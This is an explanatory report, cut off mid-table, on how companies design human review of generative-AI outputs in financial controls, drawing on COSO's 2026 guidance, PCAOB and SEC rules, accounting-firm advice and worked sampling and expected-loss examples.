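# Human review of AI outputs in high-risk financial controls: from full re-performance to risk-based sampling of exceptions

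## What is a financial control, and what changes when AI produces the output?

A financial control is a procedure that prevents errors or fraud in a financial process, or detects and corrects them. For example, one employee compares the bank statement with the cash ledger, another approves large payments, and software rejects an invoice the company has already paid. Companies and banks now give part of this work to AI. COSO, the US body behind the main framework for such controls, notes on the release page for its guidance *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* that organisations already use AI tools to automate reconciliations, which are comparisons of two sets of records that should agree. Human review of the AI's work ranges from redoing every item to checking a sample of the items the system flagged.

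### A monthly invoice match

Suppose a manufacturer receives 4,000 supplier invoices a month. For each purchase, its buyers have issued a purchase order that records the supplier, goods, quantity and agreed price. Every month the accounts payable team compares the invoices with the orders. If an invoice matches its order, with a price difference of no more than 2%, it is recorded in the accounts and sent for payment.

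The system holds an invoice for 500 valves if the order was for 400, and it holds any invoice that has no order. Each of these is an exception, an item that the system flags as unmatched, uncertain or outside policy. A clerk then has to find out what happened. The warehouse may have accepted an extra delivery, the supplier may have made a mistake, or someone may be billing for goods that never existed. An invoice that the system accepts without a flag is a passed item. The matches and flags are the control's output. The control's owner, here the head of accounts payable, is accountable for whether the team runs the match on time, follows up exceptions and records what it did.

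If the match fails, the company can pay twice, pay the wrong price or pay a fraudster. Its accounts will then show the wrong expenses and the wrong debts to suppliers. Most such errors are small, but a wrong price tolerance on the largest supplier, repeated every month, may add up to a large one.

### Internal control over financial reporting

The controls that protect a company's published accounts make up its internal control over financial reporting, or ICFR. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, defines ICFR in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing these controls. It describes ICFR as a process that a company's top executives design or supervise to provide reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable. Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty. The lawyer Cydney Posner notes in *SEC's Guidance to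 Management on Evaluating Internal Control* (2007), a summary of the official guidance, that reasonableness is not an absolute standard of exactitude.

The assurance has to cover material errors, which are those whose size or nature would matter to a reasonable user of the statements. A $300 overpayment at a company with $2 billion in sales is not material by size, but a small error that turned a loss into a profit could be material by nature.

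The PCAOB distinguishes deficiencies in a control's design, as when an invoice match never compares prices, from deficiencies in its operation, as when a clerk clears exceptions from a well-designed match without looking into them. A deficiency becomes a material weakness when it leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. The accounting firm KPMG stresses in a handbook for management, *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), that the deficiency is the control that failed to catch the error, and that a material weakness can exist even when the accounts contain no misstatement. An AI matching tool with no recorded errors can therefore still be a material weakness if that record is due more to luck than to checks on its work.

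Segregation of duties splits a process so that no single person can both commit an error or fraud and conceal it. For example, the employee who adds new suppliers to the system should not also approve their invoices. When AI is part of the process, the person who can change its configuration should not approve its output either. Otherwise, that person could raise the price tolerance from 2% to 20%, sign off each month's matches, and let a friendly supplier overcharge for years.

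In the United States, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to evaluate internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) every year and to state publicly whether it is effective. Management cannot conclude that ICFR is effective if there is even one material weakness. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, describes one acceptable evaluation method in its *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*. Management starts from the risks to the financial statements and works down to the controls that address them.

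Section 404(b) requires larger companies to get a second opinion on their controls, from the external auditor. The threshold is broadly $75 million in publicly held shares, according to the table of current rules in Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), which was open for comment until July 20, proposes limiting the requirement mostly to companies with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares. About 81% of reporting companies would then be exempt, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, although they account for only about 6.5% of the market by public float. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), expects final rules on the SEC's public-company proposals in early 2027. If the SEC adopts the change, many companies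 will have no outside opinion on their controls and will rely more on management's own checks on AI output.

### COSO's framework and its 2026 guidance

SEC rules require management to assess the effectiveness of financial controls against a suitable, recognised framework. Most companies use the one from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a joint body of five US accounting and finance associations. The SEC does not require COSO's framework, and the PCAOB also mentions a British one, the Turnbull Report, as suitable.

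COSO's current framework dates from 2013 and has five components:

- The control environment covers integrity, board oversight, competence and who answers for what.
- Risk assessment is the search for what could go wrong, fraud and significant changes included.
- Control activities are the procedures themselves, such as the invoice match.
- Information and communication means getting reliable information to the people who run the controls.
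- Monitoring checks that the rest still works.

These components are divided into seventeen principles, none of which prescribes a technology. An invoice match has to meet the same principles whether a clerk does it by hand or a language model does it.

On February 23, 2026, COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), guidance on applying the framework to generative AI, which produces text, code or other content. Three academics wrote it with one co-author each from Meta and the accounting firm EY. They sort uses of AI into eight types, one of which includes matching supplier invoices to purchase orders, and suggest controls for each. They also propose a test for when management is relying on AI output as evidence.

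This guidance is advice, not law or part of the 2013 framework. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes it from a formally issued framework, an update to one, and a set of required controls. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends against treating it as a "prescriptive rulebook". A company can ignore every example in it and still comply with section 404 if its controls satisfy the framework it has chosen, though its auditors would probably ask why it ignored them.

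### Why a few items can test a fixed rule

Suppose ordinary software does the manufacturer's match with a written rule: the supplier, order number and quantity must be the same, and the price must be within 2%. A tester locks the settings and puts through four invoices. One agrees with its order, one is priced 3% too high, one has no order and one is a duplicate. If the software treats all four correctly, it will treat the other 3,996 correctly too, because it applies the same rule to every invoice.

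Because of this property, the PCAOB allows a strategy known as benchmarking, in which an auditor who has tested a fully automated control may rely on that result in later years without repeating the test. The company's general controls over program changes, system access and computer operations must still be effective, and the auditor must verify that the control has not changed. The auditor also sets a new baseline from time to time.

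Even fixed rules can fail in ways that a small test misses. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that stops working when credits appear in a file, because its designers assumed the file would hold only positive amounts. A small test is still persuasive because a person can read the rule and see such an assumption.

### Why the same test fails for generative AI

A generative model can match an invoice for "hex bolt M8, 5 boxes of 100" to an order for 500 bolts, which the fixed rule would flag as an exception. The model produces a probable answer without a written rule that a tester could inspect, and it may give different answers for the same invoice on two runs.

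A company can reduce that variation by fixing the model version and its settings. Differences between documents are a harder problem, because a correct answer on one invoice is weak evidence about the next one if its layout and wording differ. Emett and colleagues describe a legal team whose AI tool extracted termination clauses from supplier contracts. Accuracy was high on clean PDFs but dropped sharply on scanned faxes, so a reviewer who tested only a few clean files would have approved the tool.

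An AI system's models, prompts and retrieved data can also change often, sometimes because a vendor releases an update without visible notice. In the same case, a vendor updated the software that turned scanned pages into text, and performance got worse. The team restored the old version within 24 hours, but it found the problem through quarterly monitoring, so the fault could have gone unseen for weeks. Benchmarking is a poor fit for a model that a vendor hosts and revises, because it suits stable applications whose programs a tester can identify and date.

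Errors from a generative model are also hard to spot by reading the output, because a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. They can also be more systematic than a tired clerk's scattered mistakes, since a model that misreads one supplier's template can misread every document that uses it. In another of the guidance's examples, a tool interpreted unfamiliar phrasing in a new vendor template as "no discount".

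The most instructive of these cases concerns accruals, the entries that record an expense in the month it arises even if the bill comes later. A corporate accounting team used a generative AI process to create them from past invoice patterns. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model did not pick up the change and omitted the monthly accrual. A comparison of the month's figures with expectations caught the gap, but the accountants needed longer to close the books, and the omission contributed to an adjustment the following month. A reviewer who looked only at exceptions would have missed the error because there was no entry to flag. The team then added alerts for changed billing patterns, had the controller (the head of accounting) review the accrual logic at each close, and set limits on variances beyond which a person must investigate.

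Emett and colleagues therefore conclude that controls should treat generative AI outputs as "claims requiring validation". For the manufacturer, "matched" is the result of a known comparison when it comes from the fixed rule, but when it comes from a model it is an assertion that the invoice and the order agree, which a person or a system still has to check against the documents. A person does not have to check every invoice, because Emett and colleagues want human corroboration in proportion to risk. Deloitte reaches a related conclusion, that companies have to move from assurance at a single point in time towards continuous monitoring.

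The guidance also tells companies to ask whether they need generative AI at all, because fixed rules or conventional machine learning are sometimes more reliable. The manufacturer could save money by keeping the old rule for its tidy invoices and using the model only for the messy ones.

### The company's review and the auditor's test

People use "review" for two activities carried out by different organisations. In October a clerk at the manufacturer operates the control by comparing some of the AI's matches with the invoices and orders and correcting the wrong ones. Months later an external auditor tests this control by selecting some of the clerk's reviews and checking whether the clerk did them as designed and had the competence and authority to do them.

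The PCAOB does not count the auditor's procedures as part of the company's ICFR, and it requires management to confirm in writing that it did not base its own assessment on them. A company therefore cannot skip the October review on the ground that the auditor will look at the invoices anyway. If the auditor finds a material error that the company's controls would have missed, that is an indicator of a material weakness. The auditor also cannot conclude that a control works from an absence of errors in the accounts, and has to test the control directly.

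Internal auditors often test the clerk's work too, for management's yearly assessment. Although they work for the company, they are testing the review, not performing it.

AI can also remove the clerk from the process. KPMG lists resolving exceptions without human involvement among the current uses of AI within controls. Management is still responsible for the control, but it now has to get its evidence from somewhere other than a clerk's notes.

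### Other controls, and what makes one high-risk

The same questions arise for payments, credit decisions and money-laundering alerts. A bank's software generates these alerts about suspicious transactions, and an analyst then closes or escalates them.

| Control | What the AI produces | A typical exception | A wrong passed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice match | A pairing of invoice and order | A price above the agreed one | The company overpays and misstates its expenses |
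| Payment release | An approval or a hold | A new bank account for an old supplier | Money goes to a fraudster and may be hard to recover |
| Credit decision | A score, a recommendation or a decision | Documents that do not support the stated income | The bank lends to someone who cannot repay, or refuses someone who can |
| Money-laundering alert | A proposal to close or escalate | Conflicting evidence about the customer | The bank fails to report a suspicious customer |

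Emett and colleagues name three considerations for choosing controls over AI: the effect of a potential error, how quickly the harm can spread, and how hard the error is to detect. These also work well as a definition of high risk. A control is high-risk when a wrong output could do serious damage, and more so when the damage would spread quickly or stay hidden. A payment system that sends money within seconds is riskier because an error can spread quickly. The accrual process above was riskier because a missing entry leaves no trace, which makes the error hard to detect.

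For ICFR, the PCAOB has a longer list of factors, including the materiality of the misstatements that the control should stop, the account's history of errors and the amount of judgement involved. Another factor is whether the control is automated, because the PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, if the general IT controls are effective. That presumption is fair for the manufacturer's 2% rule but much weaker for a generative AI model whose answers vary, even when access and changes are tightly controlled.

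Materiality is also the wrong measure for some of these decisions. One wrongly refused loan or wrongly closed alert can matter a great deal to the applicant, or to the victims of a crime the bank did not report, even though it is almost never material to the bank's financial statements.

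## What forms does human review take, from redoing everything to sampling exceptions?

A clerk who reviews an AI system's invoice matches may redo every match from the documents or look at a few of those the system marked as uncertain. Emett and colleagues call both human-in-the-loop review, which "ranges from full re-performance of AI outputs to risk-based sampling of exceptions". Re-performance means independently redoing the work from the source records and comparing the results.

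Human-in-the-loop review is the first of five approaches in COSO's guidance. The others are testing the system on prepared cases, comparing its output with that of another model or a fixed algorithm, monitoring the output for anomalies, and hiring a third party to validate the system. Before COSO published its guidance, Amie Thuener, Alphabet's corporate controller, named the same five at a conference in December 2025, according to KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025).

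Emett and colleagues name the two ends of the range but don't say which risks call for which, beyond their general advice to keep human corroboration in proportion to risk. Commentators were the ones who paired re-performance with high risk. UWCISA's *Governing What You Build* (2026), a blog post about the guidance, describes COSO's range as running from full re-performance in high-risk scenarios to risk-based sampling where the stakes are lower. That policy is sensible, but a controller who tells an auditor that COSO requires it is attributing the blog's wording to COSO. The paraphrase also leaves out the words "of exceptions", which changes the meaning because a sample of exceptions contains none of the items that the system passed.

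The term "human in the loop" is also loose. It usually means that a person approves an output before it takes effect, but when a company samples exceptions, most outputs take effect without anyone looking at them. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, defines the term to include anyone who directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it runs. A company can truthfully claim a human in the loop at almost any level of checking, so this section describes each practice by what the person sees, does and records.

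### Reviews that cover every item

In full re-performance, a clerk gets the invoices and purchase orders without the AI's answers. The clerk finds the order for each invoice, compares supplier, quantity and price, and writes down a result before seeing the AI's, so the AI's answer cannot influence it. The record holds both results and the reason for any difference. The AI saves no labour during full re-performance, so the practice makes most sense for a limited period. KPMG counts parallel testing against the manual process among the best practices for automated accounting work, especially work that affects external reporting.

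A faster practice is to check every output against its source. The clerk sees the AI's proposed match next to the invoice and the order, confirms or corrects it, and records which documents support it. The clerk doesn't have to search for the order, but starts from a suggested answer.

PwC's *Responsible AI in finance* gives an example of what such a check can find. An AI tool analysed a complex customer contract and identified two separate promises to the customer, but concluded that the company should treat them as one, which led to a more aggressive schedule for recording revenue. The conclusion looked plausible on its own, but management compared it with the contract's terms and separated the two promises. The preparer then checked the accounting guidance that the tool had cited and found discrepancies there too, and a technical specialist reviewed the revised memo.

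The errors a review can catch also depend on how much of the source the reviewer reads. In one of the FRC's examples, an audit firm uses AI to summarise a client's board minutes, with a citation for each statement. Checking the citations would show whether the statements are accurate but not what the summary left out, so the firm requires the auditor to read the minutes. It considered whether a more complex system might make that unnecessary, but decided it was too uncertain whether current models could consistently deliver the quality needed.

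The weakest way to review every item is to approve each one from the AI's summary alone. The clerk sees a line with the supplier, the amount and the word "matched", then clicks a button, and the system records the clerk's name and the time. The clerk can catch an error only if the summary looks odd.

*Reviewing AI in Finance Processes*, from the accounting firm BDO, describes three versions of a workflow that show how a company can gradually reach this point. In the traditional version, an employee prepares a journal entry (a record in the accounts) from an invoice, and a second employee reviews and posts it. In the next, AI generates the entry, the preparer reviews and submits it, and the second employee posts it, so two people still look at it. In the last, AI takes over the preparer's role by generating and submitting the entry, and the only human review is whatever the remaining employee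 does before posting it. BDO tells controllers to find out what the reviewer can see and whether the review is substantive or "just a sign-off".

### Reviews that cover some items

Most of the savings from AI come from letting some outputs through without human review. Emett and colleagues describe a reconciliation agent that posts a match automatically only if the match scores above a validated confidence threshold and breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to decide. A reviewer who works through the whole queue accepts or corrects each exception and records why. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company then samples the results to confirm they are still accurate.

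KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) gives an example of a company moving from full re-performance to reviewing only exceptions. At first, a software bot collects the bank balance, the ledger balance and the outstanding cheques and calculates the difference. An accountant then agrees the balances to supporting documents and investigates the difference, which KPMG describes as manually re-performing the bot's work. Later, the company changes the process so that no accountant looks at the reconciliation if the difference is within a set threshold. The bot follows fixed rules, but a company that uses AI could make the same change. One weakness is that a missing receipt of $5,000 and an unrecorded payment of $5,000 can cancel out, so the difference is zero and nobody investigates either error.

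With machine learning, the queue of exceptions is itself an AI output. In another of KPMG's examples, a company reviews royalty statements before paying them. An accountant used to review all the outliers and set aside those with a known explanation, such as a product launch or the season. A machine-learning tool now does this, trained on past data and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People investigate only the remaining outliers, so they won't see an overcharge that the tool misclassifies as a seasonal peak.

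Setup errors can also fill the queue with false exceptions. Emett and colleagues describe a shared services centre where someone had set a currency conversion parameter wrongly, so the system flagged many good matches as exceptions and the month-end close took two days longer. Under that kind of pressure, a company may start reviewing only a sample of the exceptions.

In exception sampling, the clerk reviews only part of the queue, chosen by risk, such as the largest invoices or those from the newest suppliers. The record should include the reason for the selection as well as the result. COSO's phrase can mean two things. The clerk may be sampling unresolved exceptions, in which case the company has to decide what happens to the others. If it pays those invoices anyway, the system's warning has had no effect on them. The clerk may instead be sampling resolutions, after someone else or the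 AI has resolved all the exceptions. The second arrangement is much safer, at least if a competent person resolved them.

The company learns nothing about passed items from either arrangement. To check those items, a reviewer has to re-perform a random sample of them and record how many there were, how the reviewer chose the sample and what it contained. This practice is outside COSO's stated range, but Emett and colleagues recommend something close to it elsewhere. They suggest human quality reviews of a sample of transactions, scored against set criteria, and periodic manual re-performance of reconciliations. They also list "undetected exceptions" among the main risks of automated reconciliation.

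Finally, a person can check outputs after the company has used them. The reviewer then has information that did not exist earlier, such as a supplier's complaint or the actual figure for a forecast, and records any correction and its cause. PwC describes a finance department whose AI tool misread variable terms and renewal options in leases. The team manually validated the extracted terms during the first reporting cycle, then set up periodic tests of the tool on a sample of leases. Later checks are acceptable where the company can still reverse the error. It can correct a lease balance next month, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

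### One month of 10,000 matches

To see how much the choice matters, suppose an AI system matches 10,000 invoices to purchase orders in a month and gets 100 of them wrong. It flags 800 matches as exceptions, including 60 of the wrong ones. The other 40 are among the 9,200 it passes. Suppose also that a reviewer who checks a wrong match against the documents detects and corrects it 90% of the time. This share, the catch rate, varies a great deal in practice, as a later section shows.

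| Practice | Matches checked | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-performance | 10,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Review of all exceptions | 800 | 54 | 46 |
| Review of all exceptions and a random 5% of passed items | 1,260 | about 56 | about 44 |
| Review of a random quarter of the exceptions | 200 | about 14 | about 86 |

Reviewing all the exceptions leaves 46 errors because the reviewer misses six of the 60 flagged errors and never sees the 40 that the system passed. A random quarter of the exceptions contains about 15 errors, and the reviewer corrects 13 or 14 of them.

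Sampling exceptions by risk should leave fewer errors than sampling a random quarter of them. If the 200 riskiest exceptions contain 40 of the 60 flagged errors, the reviewer corrects 36 and leaves 64. With a perfect ranking, all 60 would be in the sample and 46 errors would remain, the same number as after a review of the whole queue. At this catch rate, no selection of exceptions can leave fewer than 46. Even a reviewer who never missed anything would leave the 40 passed errors in place.

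The argument for exception review is that it requires much less checking. It corrects 60% as many errors as full re-performance with 8% of the checks, or one error for every 15 matches checked instead of one for every 111. Many companies would reasonably accept this if the flags are good and the remaining errors are small. However, reviewers who see only the exception queue can't tell whether there are 46 remaining errors, 16 or 400.

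Random checks of passed items correct few errors for the work involved. In the example, a reviewer re-performs 460 passed items to correct about two errors. The checks are useful because they let the company estimate how many errors it is missing. Two errors in 460 items suggest about 40 in 9,200, although a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

The catch rate also depends on what the reviewer sees. Suppose a clerk who approves matches from the AI's summary notices only 10% of the errors. After going through all 10,000 matches, the clerk would have missed 90 of the 100 errors, even though the log would show human approval of every match. A colleague who properly checked only 200 exceptions would miss slightly fewer.

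### Errors that leave nothing to review

The arithmetic assumes that the AI has processed every invoice. In the missing accrual case, which Emett and colleagues call "The Vanishing Accrual", there was no entry for the system to flag. A random sample of passed items would have missed the omission, as would a review of exceptions, because both cover only entries that exist.

Even full re-performance can miss an accrual the AI left out if the reviewer re-performs only the accruals the AI produced. To find the missing one, the reviewer has to work out which accruals there should be from a source the AI did not produce, such as the list of active suppliers and their contracts. COSO's phrase "full re-performance of AI outputs" could mean either procedure.

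The month-end comparison with expected figures, which caught the gap, can reveal a missing entry because it does not depend on individual items. But it works only if the gap is large enough to stand out, so a missing accrual for a minor supplier could go unnoticed amid normal monthly variation. A more precise safeguard for invoice matching is to compare the number and total value of the invoices received with those of the invoices the AI processed.

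The FRC has a similar concern about the auditors' own tools. In its second example, an AI tool scores a client's contracts for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly, and the auditor tests those above a threshold. No one reviews each contract's classification. The FRC warns that auditors may wrongly conclude they have no responsibilities for the contracts the tool did not select. While testing the selected contracts, they must stay alert for signs that the others are riskier than expected. This is a modest safeguard because the auditor is looking for problems in one set of contracts by reading another. This approach therefore depends heavily on testing the tool before use and on the auditor's other procedures.

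### When is management relying on the AI?

The form of review also affects how much evidence a company should keep. Emett and colleagues adopt a working definition under which reliance occurs when management depends on AI output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. For example, management is relying on the AI if the AI matches journal entries to supporting documents and management approves the posting "using only the AI output". Management is not relying on the AI if the AI only suggests matches and the control's owner re-performs the match "on all or a sample of items" and documents the review.

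Where there is reliance, they expect the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. The company should document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it selected samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. Without reliance, the expectations may be proportionately lower.

This distinction is convincing when the owner re-performs everything, because the control would then work just as well if all the AI's answers were wrong. It is much less convincing when the owner re-performs only a sample. If the owner re-performs 500 of the 10,000 matches, the other 9,500 enter the accounts because the AI matched them. Management then depends on AI output for 95% of the items, which fits COSO's definition of reliance, yet COSO's example treats this case as not being reliance.

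Treating the sample as evidence about the whole still depends on a belief about the AI. If the owner finds no errors in 500 matches, the owner's work supports management's belief that the AI handled the other 9,500 invoices equally well. That belief would be hard to defend if the model had changed halfway through the month, or if nobody could explain how the owner had picked the 500. The company therefore needs records of the model version and the sampling method, which are on the list that Emett and colleagues reserve for reliance.

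The accounting firms classify the control by who does the work. In KPMG's view, a company relies on the manual control when a person reviews or re-performs the AI's output before it moves on through the process, just as a manager reviews an employee's work. In its bank example, the bot operates the control for every account it reconciles within the threshold. Under BDO's test, the tool may have become part of the key control if the company depends on it for a complete and accurate result without a first layer of human review. Under either test, applied item by item to the 10,000 matches, the company relies on the owner for the 500 and on the AI for the 9,500. It is prudent to keep the fuller evidence.

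The definition may well change. KPMG calls AI reliance an emerging topic and notes that COSO does not prescribe how a company should make its AI reliable. Firms already differ on the details of documentation. Emett and colleagues want records that show what the company evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, with the goal of "traceability, not paperwork". EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* goes further and argues that the record must exist within the reporting period in which management relied on the AI. COSO's guidance contains no such explicit rule, but it is a reasonable precaution because a reviewer can rarely reconstruct a model's output months later.

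### What the accounting firms and FEI recommend

In *AI for ICFR*, Elggren, Qiu and Norton (2026) of the accounting firm Crowe set out the most concrete scheme, which sorts uses of AI into three tiers. They present the tiers as an illustration for companies to adapt.

| Tier | Examples | What people do | Possible controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high risk | Manual journal entries, fair value estimates, forecasts | Review and approve each output before use | Those of tier 2, plus real-time review |
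| 2, moderate risk | Accounts payable accruals, reconciliations, account analysis | Monitor the process and step in on exceptions | Those of tier 3, plus sampling, tracking of exception rates and periodic reassessment of governance |
| 3, low risk | Data extraction, support for matching | Set the rules and periodically review output for exceptions | Change management, logging, approval and checks for drift |

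For tier 1, the evidence is a reviewer's sign-off, a re-performance or documented corroboration for each item or sample. For processes that people only monitor, the evidence is exception logs, threshold changes and resolved alerts. Elggren and colleagues call the monitored systems "human-led agents" and report that companies do not yet use them widely in financial processes, because ownership and governance are harder to define.

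The scheme gives a company a starting point, but its second tier can miss entries that the AI leaves out. The tier includes accounts payable accruals, where people step in on exceptions, but in COSO's example an accrual disappeared without raising an exception. The tier's other controls would not necessarily have caught this, because the exception rate would have stayed the same and a sample of existing entries would not have included the missing one. A company that adopts these tiers should add a comparison with expected totals wherever the AI could leave something out.

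Anthony Fulmore, an accounting professor, similarly sets the depth of review by how much judgement a task involves. In *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close*, Fulmore (2026) recommends light review for a small, rule-based bank match, but says an accrual estimate drafted by AI should get the same review as an analyst's estimate. He wants the checklist for the monthly close to name the reviewers, and the software to keep its inputs, steps, exceptions and the basis for each match so that a reviewer can inspect them later. He treats vendors' claims of 90% match rates as marketing until a client reproduces them with its own data. Even then, a match rate would measure only the share of items matched, including any matched incorrectly.

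Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance executives and one of COSO's five sponsors, has its own guidance. FEI (2026) released its *AI Framework: Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* on June 25, four months after COSO's publication. A committee of controllers and chief accounting officers from large companies wrote it. They recommend four approaches, which are COSO's five without third-party validation:

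- Human-in-the-loop review places people at strategic decision points to validate outputs.
- Performance testing compares the AI's output with known correct answers on a prepared set of cases.
- Multi-model validation compares the main system with an independent "challenger" model.
- Data analytics looks for trends and anomalies in the system's output.

A company may use one of these forms of review or combine several, and the framework also covers how to manage and resolve outliers. FEI defines human-in-the-loop review by where a person steps in, while COSO's range describes how much the person checks. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* explains that even the people responsible for an AI system may be unable to inspect the logic behind its output, so the committee concentrates on results that they can test. This is practical, but it makes the choice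 of test cases and reviewed items more important, because the company has no other view of what the system is doing.

In practice, most finance departments are still cautious. KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (2026), a summary of what controllers and chief accounting officers tell the firm, reports that companies strongly emphasize human-in-the-loop controls for almost all uses of AI. They largely keep AI out of core journal entry processing and financial statement preparation, and they apply stricter controls to financial recording than to productivity tools. Deloitte likewise recommends fitting the level of human involvement to each use, and suggests tracking the percentage of outputs that people override. A change in that percentage can be an early sign that the model's performance has shifted, but a low percentage is reassuring only if reviewers are really checking the outputs.

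KPMG expects companies to move gradually from human review to automated controls as their confidence in the models grows. It also says some early adopters have reduced checking by using AI to write code that then does the accounting work. A person can review and test the code before use. The code applies a fixed rule to the invoices, so it gives the same result each time it runs on the same data. People need to repeat the review when someone changes the code or when invoices arrive that its author did not foresee.

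## How do firms decide which AI outputs a person must review?

A company that no longer checks every output has to choose which ones a person reviews. Guidance from COSO and the accounting firms mostly lists factors to weigh. A company that can estimate its losses and the AI's error rate can also calculate whether a review is worth its cost. Many systems then select individual outputs for review using a confidence score, which estimates how likely an output is to be right.

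### The factors that call for more review

Elggren and colleagues rank uses of AI by their impact on the financial statements, how much judgement and automation they involve, and how reliable the data is. The table combines these criteria with COSO's three (effect, speed and difficulty of detection) and adds whether the company can undo an error and whether the input is of a new kind.

| Factor | Lighter review | Heavier review |
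|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | A $40 stationery invoice | A $400,000 machine |
| Reversibility | An accrual the team can correct next month | A payment to a new bank account |
| Speed of spread | A draft that waits for the month-end close | A changed supplier record that every later invoice uses |
| Difficulty of later detection | A missed payment, which the supplier will complain about | A missing accrual |
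| Judgement | Copying an invoice number | Estimating the value of an unlisted investment |
| Autonomy | The AI suggests a match | The AI matches, posts and pays |
| Novelty of the input | A familiar supplier's usual layout | The first invoice in a new layout |

Novelty is easy to overlook because a low-value, routine document can still be the first of its kind. The company whose tool misread a new contract template as "no discount" now flags new templates automatically. It also takes a day each quarter to check the tool's accuracy across all active suppliers. Emett and colleagues recommend that two people review any new template before the company uses the tool on it.

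Firms can also let AI assign the reviews. In one example, an internal audit department used generative AI to send working papers to reviewers with the right expertise. The system sent a control-testing project to a junior employee because the project had the wrong tag. The department now requires a second check before the system routes high-risk papers.

If a company scores each use of AI from 1 to 5 on the seven factors, it is safer to let a high score on any one factor trigger a review than to rely on the average. An instant payment might score 5 for reversibility and speed and 1 for everything else. Its average would be about 2, even though nobody could get the money back. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves a similar point about systems that read financial documents. Whatever weights an evaluator chooses, one system can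 beat another on the weighted average and still be worse on the dimension that matters most. The paper's remedy is a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as wrong amounts or wrong signs. Supervisors also sort uses of AI into risk tiers, which a later section covers.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple rule compares the loss that a review should prevent with the cost of the review. A person should review an item when

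p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, L is the loss if the error gets through, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and c is the cost of the review, including the cost of any delay.

Suppose a review at the manufacturer costs $6, the clerks catch 80% of the errors in the matches they review, and the AI gets 0.5% of matches wrong. If an error on an invoice would cost $400, a review saves an average of 0.005 × $400 × 0.8 = $1.60, so the invoice should pass without review. If an error would cost $40,000, a review saves an average of $160, so a clerk should do it. A review breaks even when an error would cost $1,500.

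The result depends heavily on the share of errors the reviewer catches. A clerk who approves matches from the AI's summary might catch only 10% of errors. At $6 each, these approvals are worthwhile only when the potential loss exceeds $12,000. On a $10,000 invoice, where the whole amount is at stake, such an approval costs $6 and saves $5 on average. A proper check against the documents might cost $20, catch 90% of errors and save $45 on average. The company should therefore improve the review before concluding that the invoice doesn't need one.

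Lonkar derives a slightly more general version of the rule, in which a reviewed item still has some chance of being wrong, which can include errors the reviewer introduces. If the clerks catch 80% of wrong matches but also wrongly change 0.2% of the right ones, a review removes about half as many errors on balance, and the break-even loss rises to about $3,000.

When a company has more items worth reviewing than its staff can check, it should start with those where a review saves the most for its cost, which aren't always the riskiest. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of error, its impact, whether a reviewer can fix it and the cost of review. For example, an estimate of future cash flow may be very uncertain, but a clerk with no better information can't improve it. The evidence for ranking items this way is still thin. When reviewers could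 check 20% of the answers in the paper's benchmark, ranking by risk alone reduced exposure to wrong answers nearly as much as the fuller ranking. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, but this depended on assumptions about which types of error people can fix.

### Where the rule fails

The company may not know the error rate p, because a new system has no record and an old record may come from different documents. If the true rate in the example were 5% instead of 0.5%, reviewing the $400 invoice would save $16 and be worth the money. A cautious company uses the highest plausible rate until it has evidence from its own data.

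Errors can also share a cause. Suppose a supplier sends 300 invoices a month, each with $400 at stake, and the AI has a 0.5% chance of misreading the supplier's template and getting all of them wrong. No invoice is worth a $6 review on its own. But a clerk who checks one and finds the fault can stop the other 299 errors as well. With $120,000 at stake in total, that check saves $480 on average. This is a strong argument for checking at least one invoice from every template, however small the amounts.

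For extreme losses, the rule's result depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. Suppose an error in a treasury transfer would cost $500 million, and the company puts the chance at one in 100 million. A review would save $4 on average, so the rule would not require one. But no company has enough data to tell one in 100 million from one in a million, and at one in a million the review would save $400. The rule also weighs a loss only by its size and probability, even if that loss would bankrupt the company.

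Finally, some duties don't depend on cost. The law may entitle a loan applicant to human involvement even if the review costs more than it saves. The bank's calculation will also cover only the bank's own loss unless it includes the applicant's loss in L.

### Routing by confidence score

COSO's reconciliation agent, described in the previous section, combines a confidence threshold with a policy check. Emett and colleagues don't give a figure for the threshold, and the right threshold depends on how much the company can lose.

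The policy check is needed because a system can be wrong even when its confidence is high. In an invented example from Lonkar, a model reads a payroll payment of 480,000 as money coming in. It has copied the digits correctly, so its confidence could well be high, but the running balance on the statement no longer adds up. A fixed check detects the mismatch, blocks the posting and sends the item to a reviewer.

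If a score of 98% really means a 2% chance of error, the company can put it straight into the expected-loss rule. With a $6 review and an 80% catch rate, the thresholds are:

| Loss if the output is wrong | Review if the chance of error is above | Confidence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Never worth reviewing | Any |
| $50 | 15% | 85% |
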